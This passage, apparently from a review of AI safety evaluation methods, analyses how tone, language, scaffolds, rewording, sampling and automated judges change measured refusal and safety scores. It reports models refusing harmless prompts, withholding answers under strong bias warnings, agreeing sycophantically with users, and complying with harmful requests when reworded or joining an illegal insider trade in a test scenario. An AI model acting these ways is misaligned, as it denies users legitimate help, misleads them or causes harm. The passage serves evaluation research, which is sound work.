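Several recent studies have tested whether models respond differently to polite and rude users, but most measured the accuracy or quality of answers rather than refusal. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the tones.

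| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 70.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 82.4 | 71.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had its best score with threatening prompts and ChatGPT-5-nano had its worst, so the effect of tone depends on the model. The scoring would probably have counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so some of the drop under threats could be refusal, but Dobariya and Kumar didn't count refusals separately.

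Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, found a smaller effect of tone. They tested three models in six subject areas with very polite, neutral and very rude questions. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons between tones within a subject area were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. They suggest that later studies measure safety compliance.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,500 responses from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Deferential prompts worked best in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The paper's eight measures of quality include toxicity and clarity but not refusal.

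These results give evaluators a reason to test whether tone affects refusal and to expect any effect to vary between models. They don't show how large that effect is, because a rude opening can make a model get a biology question wrong without changing which harmful requests it refuses.

### A formal decomposition with language as a facet

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, ran the kind of G study that research on refusal needs, but on political neutrality. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The team then used a statistical classifier to find where the neutral passages fell between the model's own passages for and against the position, a location they call the neutral point.

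| Source of variance in the neutral point | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|
| Language | 1.01 |
| Topic | 3.13 |
| Model | 0.04 |
| Language × topic | 6.42 |
| Model × language | 0.26 |
| Model × topic | 0.06 |
| Model × language × topic | 1.07 |
| Differences between passages in the same combination | 88.02 |

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. They compare language and its interaction with topic, which together make up 7.4% of the total, with the four components that involve the model, which together make up 1.4%. Most of the effect of language depends on the topic, so a single correction for each language would not remove it.

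Both figures are much smaller than the 88% that comes from differences between passages in the same combination. The ten neutral passages came from ten different prompts, and setting the temperature to zero hardly changed this share in the five models the team retested. Most of the variation therefore comes from the wording of the prompt rather than from random word choice by the model.

The effect of language also includes the effect of translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases in the prompts once into each language, so an unusual translation would look like an effect of the language itself. The team estimated how much wording matters by comparing near-synonyms within a language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Ordinary differences in word choice therefore probably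 don't explain the whole effect of language, but only a second, independent translation could settle this. A study of refusal across languages would also need a second translation, and a check that each translated item still measures the same tendency.

The small component for models doesn't establish that models also differ little in refusal. Amayuelas and colleagues placed each model's neutral passages on a scale made from that model's own arguments, which may remove some of the differences between models. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4-mini, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen-Plus produced 84% of the 790 refusals found among about 74,000 responses. GPT-5.4-mini refused 5.45% of its prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large refused none.

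Models also declined to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for one. Kimi-K2, for example, refused 33 requests to argue against a position and one to argue for it. Amayuelas and colleagues treated refusals as missing data and found that language remained the largest source of structured variation in the neutral point after they removed the affected combinations. They did not split the variance in refusal itself into components, so their analysis can't show how much of it comes from language.

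## How response format, scaffolding and wording change measured safety

After choosing a persona, register and language, an evaluator still has to decide how to present each test item to the model. The model can pick from a list of answers or write its own, and it can receive the request directly or through a scaffold, a program that calls the model in several steps. These choices can change a safety score by changing the model's behaviour or by changing the test itself.

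### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

In the October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The models answered the same items directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses.

In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

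Only one of the four benchmarks measures refusal. It mixes 375 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which the model should answer, with 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse. The other three are multiple-choice tests. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and the sycophancy benchmark measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinions. The table gives the share of safe responses with direct calls, then the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

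| Benchmark | Direct (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusal) | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat a change of less than two points as negligible, and the pooled results for ReAct and multi-agent scaffolding both meet that standard. But ReAct lowered the score on the refusal benchmark by 5.2 points, so the pooled figure would mislead someone interested in refusal.

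The 6.7-point rise under map-reduce also needs careful interpretation, because three quarters of the prompts in the refusal benchmark are harmless. A model that refuses fewer prompts of every kind will therefore usually score higher. GPT-5.2's false refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1% under map-reduce, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

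Gringras built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models. Leaving Opus out shrinks the pooled fall under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

The map-reduce workers rarely received the answer options. Gringras recorded the text sent at each step of 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained option markers such as "(A)", but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The workers answered open-ended sub-questions, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

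To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 100 BBQ items and 100 TruthfulQA items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped. Missing options therefore probably caused much of the fall on these two benchmarks, but not all of it. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, because asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by only −0.4 to +5.5 points.

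Running these benchmarks through a similar scaffold is likely to lower scores. But if a model does worse on a multiple-choice question because most of its calls did not include the answer choices, the lower score is weak evidence that the model has become less safe.

The instructions inside a scaffold can also affect accuracy. A chain of four calls with mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points. When the same four calls included strong warnings about bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Most of the loss came from questions where the passage gave the answer. On those, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. This resembles false refusal, since the model withholds an answer it has no reason to withhold.

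### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce had almost no average effect on sycophancy, but individual models changed greatly on the same items. The share of responses that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Each score comes from about 500 items, so shifts of 17 and 19 points are far too large to be sampling error. The ranking also changed, with Opus leading GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points under direct calls but trailing it by 13.6 under map-reduce.

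Part of the explanation may be that the models copied details about the user into their sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Both models gave in to the user much more often on those items. However, DeepSeek mentioned these details most often, for 58.0% of items, and its score fell by only 4.2 points.

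### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 items, once with answer options and once without. The set included questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
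| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Measured safety was about 5 to 20 points higher when models wrote their own answers than when they picked from multiple-choice options. But a program read off the letters the models chose, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. The gaps may therefore reflect the scoring methods as well as the models' behaviour, and a lenient judge could raise the score even if behaviour stayed the same. The open-ended score was lower on MMLU, which is some evidence against general leniency, though the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark.

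The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. In the multiple-choice version it was GPT-5.2, at 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus. In the open-ended version it was Opus, at 75.0% compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

This experiment left out the refusal benchmark, but Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues measured refusal in both formats in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). They tested two small models on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and on an open-ended version they made by removing the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open-ended questions, and Qwen3-8B refused them much less often. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended runs.

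The models also chose the correct option about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. A score on such a test can therefore measure a model's knowledge while revealing almost nothing about what it would refuse to discuss. Here too the scoring differed between formats. For multiple choice, Epifantsev and colleagues looked only at the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so a response that gave a letter and then objected would not have counted as a refusal.

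### What the variance table measures

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also divides up the variance in the 60,112 outcomes of the main study, each of which is either safe or not.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Residual | 77.6 |

The shares add up to slightly less than 100% because gaps in the data make the sources overlap. The main gap is Gemini's sycophancy scores, which Gringras excluded because the responses came from a different version of Gemini.

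The benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance, about 33 times as much as the scaffold. A large share was to be expected, because the four benchmarks define safety differently and vary in difficulty. Replacing the sycophancy benchmark with an easier one would shrink that share. For ranking models, it is more useful to compare the 1.5% explained by the model with the 1.9% explained by the interaction between model and benchmark. Consistent differences between models were no larger than differences that depended on the benchmark.

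The scaffold's share of the variance is small partly because single yes-or-no outcomes vary so much. The average safety rates under the four conditions were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, which have a variance of about 0.0009. A single response with a 74% chance of being safe has a variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The first variance is just under 0.5% of the second, even though one scaffold lowered safety by more than seven points.

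Averaging across models and benchmarks hides larger effects. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score was 9.7 points above its direct score with the multi-agent scaffold and 37.8 points below it with map-reduce, a range of 47.5 points. The scaffold's main effect averages over this combination of model and benchmark and 22 others, so gains in some cancel losses in others. Even without averaging, a gap this large would explain only about 25% of the variance in a model's responses if half came from a condition where 90% were safe and half from one where 42.5% were.

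The 77.6% residual includes more than chance variation. The table has no row for items, so the residual also includes differences in difficulty between items within each benchmark, items that only some models get wrong, and items on which a particular scaffold changes the answer.

There is some evidence that lasting differences between items are large. Gringras compared direct and scaffolded responses by the same model to the same item, and 14.8% of 46,354 pairs changed between safe and unsafe or between right and wrong. If every response had an independent 75% chance of being safe, 37.5% of pairs would differ. Differences between benchmarks and between models explain some of why the pairs agreed more often than that, but together they account for only about a fifth of the variance in the main study. Much of the remaining agreement probably comes from lasting differences between items.

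For the same reason, these percentages can't be compared directly with the 14% of variation that models accounted for in Li and colleagues' published persona scores. Those scores were averaged over hundreds of items, which removes most of the variation between single responses. Leaving out the residual here gives a closer comparison. Benchmarks then account for about 72% of the remaining variation, models for 7% and scaffolds for 2%.

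### What five models can establish

The generalizability coefficient in *Safety Under Scaffolding* applies to a model's average score over all four benchmarks and all four conditions. Gringras treated both scaffolds and benchmarks as samples from larger groups, so the coefficient is

G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/4 + σ²(mb)/4 + σ²(msb)/16]

where m stands for models, s for scaffolds (counting direct calls as one) and b for benchmarks. The calculation uses the 80 average scores of the five models that have a score in every cell, so it leaves out Gemini.

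The estimate is 0.251, and the variance component for models is 0.00069, so the other three terms must add up to about 0.0021. In percentage points, the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 2.6, while the error in each measured average has a standard deviation of 4.5. On these estimates, the gap between two models' averages would usually come more from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds than from a steady difference between the models.

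However, the 95% interval is so wide that the ranking could be worthless or quite good, and small changes in the data change the estimate a lot.

| Data used | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| All six models, fitted by restricted maximum likelihood | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

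As with the four models in the persona study, the main problem is the small number of models. Even if an evaluator knew the exact long-run averages of five models, the usual 95% interval for the variance between them would run from about a third to about eight times the estimate. Adding more items to each benchmark would not narrow that interval.

The published interval is itself rough because it comes from a bootstrap of only five models. Gringras drew five models from the original five 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated G each time. Only 126 different sets are possible, and about 96% of draws leave out at least one model.

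The study can show that a particular scaffold affects particular models differently, as map-reduce did with Opus and Llama 4, because each of those comparisons uses hundreds of items. But five models are too few to estimate how reliable a combined safety score would be for models in general, and the paper's projection of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is uncertain for the same reason. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on one combined score, which is reasonable because the score's reliability is unknown, though it has not been shown to be low. The coefficient is even less informative about refusal, since three of the four benchmarks measure something else.

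### Rewording a request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how much refusal depends on wording alone. They gave five models 370 harmful requests from published benchmarks, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They ran the models at temperature zero. The judge's labels for unsafe compliance agreed well with a person's (kappa 0.86 on 185 responses).

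Rewording the requests changed the average rate of unsafe compliance little. Across the five models, it was 12.4% for the original wording and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the others. Responses to individual requests were much less stable. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. When two of the models received the original wording five times, no response changed between safe and unsafe, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between wordings.

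Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording makes models look safer than they are. This is true if a request counts as unsafe whenever any of its wordings gets an unsafe response. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rises from 14.9% to 27.8%, though a rate defined this way can't fall as wordings are added. On average, the original wording made the models look slightly less safe than the full set did, since unsafe compliance across all five wordings and all five models averages 10.9%. Some of that difference comes from requests that lost their harmful meaning when reworded, as the judge found the intent preserved in only 82.4% of the indirect questions.

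A G study of the 25 published rates attributes about 53% of the variance to models, 6% to wordings and 41% to the residual. The choice of items should account for no more than about a quarter of that residual, so most of it is probably a real interaction between model and wording. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied unsafely more often than GPT-4o-mini in the original English (14.9% against 7.6%) but less often in Chinese (7.8% against 13.5%). A wider range of wordings could give different variance shares, because the team made three of the four alternative wordings with the same translation software.

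Responses to harmless requests were at least as unstable. For 6.0% to 18.0% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, the models answered the original wording but refused another. These prompts cover different subjects from the harmful ones, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied the same problem with about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into sets of close paraphrases. They compared each refused prompt with the most similar prompts the model had accepted, and found that models that refuse more often are not always less consistent. An evaluator therefore can't determine from an overall false refusal rate whether a model consistently declines certain subjects or reacts to particular phrases. The evidence is limited because the team identified refusals by keywords and used an automatic similarity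 test that was loose enough to let through some changes of meaning.

### Prompt length and well-known prompts

Lengthening a prompt can change how often a model refuses, even when the added text is meaningless. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave models harmful tasks that required software tools, then added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at the maximum length, while the main text says the rate fell by half. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

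These changes may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model might refuse because it has lost track of its task, and a model that refuses less but can't finish anything is not necessarily more dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Evaluators who test long prompts should therefore include harmless tasks of the same length.

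Models can also respond differently to a published safety prompt than to rewordings of it. Researchers tested several models on a widely circulated insider-trading scenario and 200 rewordings of different lengths, running each version 100 times. Llama 3.3 went along with the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published text, but in about 1% of runs with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

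The published text made Llama 3.3 look much less safe. One possible explanation is that the prompt appeared in the training data, but rewordings of about the same length also raised the rate, so length or detail may be responsible for part of the effect. A single scenario is not enough to tell how common this is, or whether other published prompts make models look safer than they are, as might be expected if developers had trained the models to refuse them.

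## Variation from repeated sampling and from judges

A judge may label a model's response to a plain request as a refusal, and its response to the same request under a persona as an answer. The model may have reacted to the persona, it may have responded differently by chance, or the judge may have labelled two similar responses differently. An evaluator who sees only the two labels can't tell which of these happened.

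### Sending the same request twenty times

To measure the effect of chance, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open-weight models. Each model received every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

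Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's responses that received the most common label. A request with 11 refusals, 6 partial answers and 3 full answers has an index of 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model. The flip rate is looser because it counts every request whose label changed at least once.

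| Model | Flip rate, all 20 runs (%) | Five runs at temperature 0 (%) | Five runs at temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 18.4 |

The rate for all 20 runs includes the effect of changing the temperature, so the other two columns are better measures of random variation. Flip rates also rise with the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal is 23% in five runs and 64% in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

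The rate at which two runs disagree is more useful for judging whether a persona or register matters. Llama's average stability index at temperature 1 was 0.926, which implies that 10% to 15% of requests would get different labels in two runs. An evaluator who adds a persona before the second run should expect about that many changes even if the persona has no effect.

Most of these changes cancel out in the overall refusal rate. With 876 requests, chance alone would rarely move Llama's rate by more than about 2.5 percentage points between two runs. If the evaluator sends each request once, the usual margin of error already includes this variation, because the spread of single responses reflects both chance and differences between requests.

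The instability is also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore concerns requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear.

Larsen also found that 92.5% of Llama's individual responses matched the most common label across all 20 runs. When only runs at the same temperature were compared, the figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All three figures are slightly too high because each response also counts towards the most common label it is compared with.

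Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten when pooling several temperatures. This advice is for labelling each request correctly. Estimating only the overall refusal rate takes fewer repeats.

### Chance and persona in the same data

Some refusals depend on both the persona and chance. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had language models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma as each of 627 fictional women. They ran every persona three times at a temperature of 0.1. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that repeatedly refused the whole questionnaire. It refused at least once for 107 personas, but all three times for only 17.

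Given these counts, a single run would have produced between 47 and 77 refusals on average, and which personas were refused would have changed from run to run. An evaluator who ran the test only once might have tried to explain why the model refused one woman and not another, when the difference was partly due to chance.

But luck can't explain all of the variation. If all 627 personas had the same chance of refusal, at most about one would have had three refusals in a row, whereas 17 did. This is evidence that some personas were more likely to cause a refusal. Sharma and colleagues found higher refusal rates for personas aged 15 to 18 and for very religious ones.

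### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model chooses the most probable token at every step, which can hide its uncertainty. A request it would refuse 55% of the time at an ordinary temperature can look as firmly refused as one it would refuse 99% of the time.

Miller gives an example in which setting the temperature to zero leaves the variance of a single answer's score unchanged but stops repeated sampling from reducing it. In the example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At an ordinary temperature, the score on a single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between the questions and 1/6 from chance. Repeating each question many times removes almost all of the 1/6. At temperature zero, chance contributes nothing, but the model gets each question either always right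 or always wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

A change of temperature can also change the ranking of models. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open-weight models on XSTest under 48 combinations of prompt template, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. All six possible rankings appeared, but one appeared only at a temperature of 0.7. Each score at that temperature was an average over five seeds, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The models may really rank differently at that temperature, although a close result could still be due to chance.

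Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical responses. In an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, running a large model 1,000 times on the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. The main cause, as Willison (2025) explains, is that providers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size slightly changes the arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the response follows from that token. Software that prevents this made all 1,000 responses identical, but *GYROval* (2026) reports that it reduces processing speed by roughly a third. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

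### How much the judge adds

Judges can also label identical responses differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 of Larsen's requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, gave mixed labels to nine of these 154 sets (5.8%), but to only 1 of 643 sets of identical responses from Llama.

Those nine sets account for at least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature zero. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would cause about 51 changes, more than half of the total. This estimate is rough because responses that vary may be easier or harder to label. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

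Differences between judges had a larger effect on the refusal rate. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Llama 3.1 70B classed 87.0% of the responses as refusals, and Claude classed 80.4%. Many of the disagreements were over responses that Claude considered partial compliance.

The gap between the judges also depended on the tested model. The published totals imply the following refusal rates, in per cent.

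| Tested model | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.9 | 81.3 |

Qwen is ahead by nearly eight points with one judge and by two with the other. Changing the judge sometimes reverses the order of the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a test in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an unsafe compliance rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

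Messing estimated the judge's contribution with a G study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 requests, which left 141 request-response pairs after he dropped three refusals. Three language models judged every pair, using five wordings of the judging instructions and several temperatures, with eight repeats. The table gives the main sources of variance in the benchmark's average score.

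| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 |
| Item, within a category of harm | 20.8 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 |
| Wording × judge | 12.4 |
| Wording | under 0.5 |

Disagreement between judges over particular items matters less for the average score than for single verdicts, because much of it averages out over 141 items. A judge that is stricter overall shifts the average no matter how many items there are, so a small difference in strictness can become the largest source of error. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three judges, but the judge-related components still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge.

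The study varied the wording of the judge's instructions, using five versions, and the judge's temperature, while the tested models' responses stayed fixed. The tiny share for wording therefore does not show that safety scores are independent of the prompt, or how the tested models would have reacted to another wording, persona or temperature. The result is compatible with the large persona effects in other studies. Measuring the effects of these conditions on both the tested models and the judges would require new responses from the models in every condition and several judges to label them. Messing also notes that his decomposition does not capture interactions between tested models and judges, such as the one in Larsen's data.

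### When a judge errs more in one condition

A judge whose error rate changes with the persona or register can make a model's behaviour appear to differ between conditions when it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of harmful requests in each of three conditions, including a villain persona and a slang register. The judge overcounts unsafe responses from the villain because it often mistakes a menacing tone for harmful content, and undercounts them in slang because it often misses harmful content there.

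| | Plain | Villain persona | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe compliance rate (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe responses that the judge detects (%) | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Safe responses that the judge calls unsafe (%) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Measured unsafe compliance rate (%) | 10.8 | 18.0 | 7.8 |

Judge errors can make a model seem less safe with a villain persona and safer with slang, even when it is equally safe with the persona, with slang and with neither. More items or repeats would only make these false effects look more certain. If the judge makes the same errors with every model, a generalizability study will count them as a main effect of the condition. If the judge misjudges villain responses more often for some models than for others, the errors will look like an interaction between model and condition.

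Such errors are likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses from four models, each prompted in five ways. The judges' accuracy varied with the tested model, the way of prompting and the type of harm. For direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma's 27B model, in samples where guessing would score 50%. Tone also matters. The paper cites earlier research in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

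The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip applies to an unusually hard set of responses. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already classified as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Accuracy on all the responses would probably be much higher. Because of this selection, the study also can't show how often judges miss harmful content. It is better evidence that a judge's accuracy changes between conditions than of how accurate judges are overall.

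Using several judges is only a partial solution, because they can share the same weakness. For some types of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

Human labels from every condition can reveal the problem. The evaluator takes a random sample of responses from each condition, including some that the judge called safe, and asks people to label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's detection rate and false alarm rate in that condition. The evaluator can then correct the measured rate:

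true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the villain persona, this gives (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%, and the false effect disappears. The UK government's AI Security Institute has proposed statistical models that estimate the tested model's behaviour and the judge's quality together.

The evaluator should check the judge separately in each condition, because a pooled check averages the judge's errors over the conditions. Detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 10% would take roughly 200 safe responses per condition, because with 50 the difference could easily be chance. Estimating the detection rate is harder when unsafe responses are rare. If about 10% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 of them, so the evaluator should label extra responses that the judge called unsafe and adjust the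 estimate for oversampling them.

The published studies of personas and registers fall well short of this. In the study of 25 personas, people labelled 100 responses from one model, or four per persona if the sample was evenly spread. Judge error could therefore explain some of the variance attributed to personas, though probably not most of it, because the differences were so large. The Bengali study had 300 human labels for five conditions, and its gap between formal and colloquial requests ranged from 2 to 21 points depending on the automated judge.

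## Whether refusal is one trait or several

A refusal score may combine several tendencies, even when most of its variation comes from lasting differences between models. Suppose a test contains 100 requests about weapons and 50 requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Model A refuses 95 of the weapons requests and 20 of the lyrics requests, while model B refuses 75 and 40. Both refuse 115 of the 150 requests, or 77%. Even if both scores stayed the same under every persona and register, a company worried about weapons would still have reason to prefer A. If the test had contained more lyrics requests, B would have scored higher than A.

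One number per model is enough if refusal is a single tendency, but if it is several, an evaluator needs a separate score and trait share for each.

### Item response theory

Models may refuse weapons requests more often than lyrics requests without having two separate tendencies, because one kind of request may simply be easier to refuse. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, takes such differences into account. Its two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives the probability that a model refuses an item as

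P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, which evaluators can't observe directly and must estimate from its responses. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model refuses it half the time, so only strict models usually refuse a difficult item. The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the probability of refusal rises with θ around that point. The table applies the formula to three invented items.

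| Item | a | b | Refusal when θ = 0 (%) | Refusal when θ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −3 | 95 | 98 |
| Medium, low discrimination | 1 | 0.5 | 38 | 62 |
| Medium, high discrimination | 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 88 |

The last item separates the two models best and the easy one hardly separates them, but the model with the higher θ is more likely to refuse each item. With a single θ and positive discriminations, no choice of a and b can make model A stricter about weapons and model B stricter about lyrics. Multidimensional IRT allows this by giving each model several values of θ.

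Two variants of the formula matter for the evidence below. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a minimum refusal probability for each item.

### How to test for one dimension

Factor analysis looks for underlying variables, or factors, that explain the correlations between scores. If one tendency drives the scores on a set of benchmarks, models that score high on one will tend to score high on the others, and a single factor can reproduce all the correlations. If the benchmarks form clusters that correlate internally but not with each other, the analysis needs more factors. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a dimension accounts for, so a first eigenvalue much larger than the second suggests one dominant dimension.

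Another test is to hide some of the responses, fit models with one and with several dimensions to the rest, and compare how well they predict the hidden ones. Adding dimensions can always improve the fit to the visible responses, because the model can fit chance patterns, but those patterns don't help it predict the hidden responses. Researchers often measure the errors with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the observed response. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.693, and lower is better.

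### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the θ estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that defined them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
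|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

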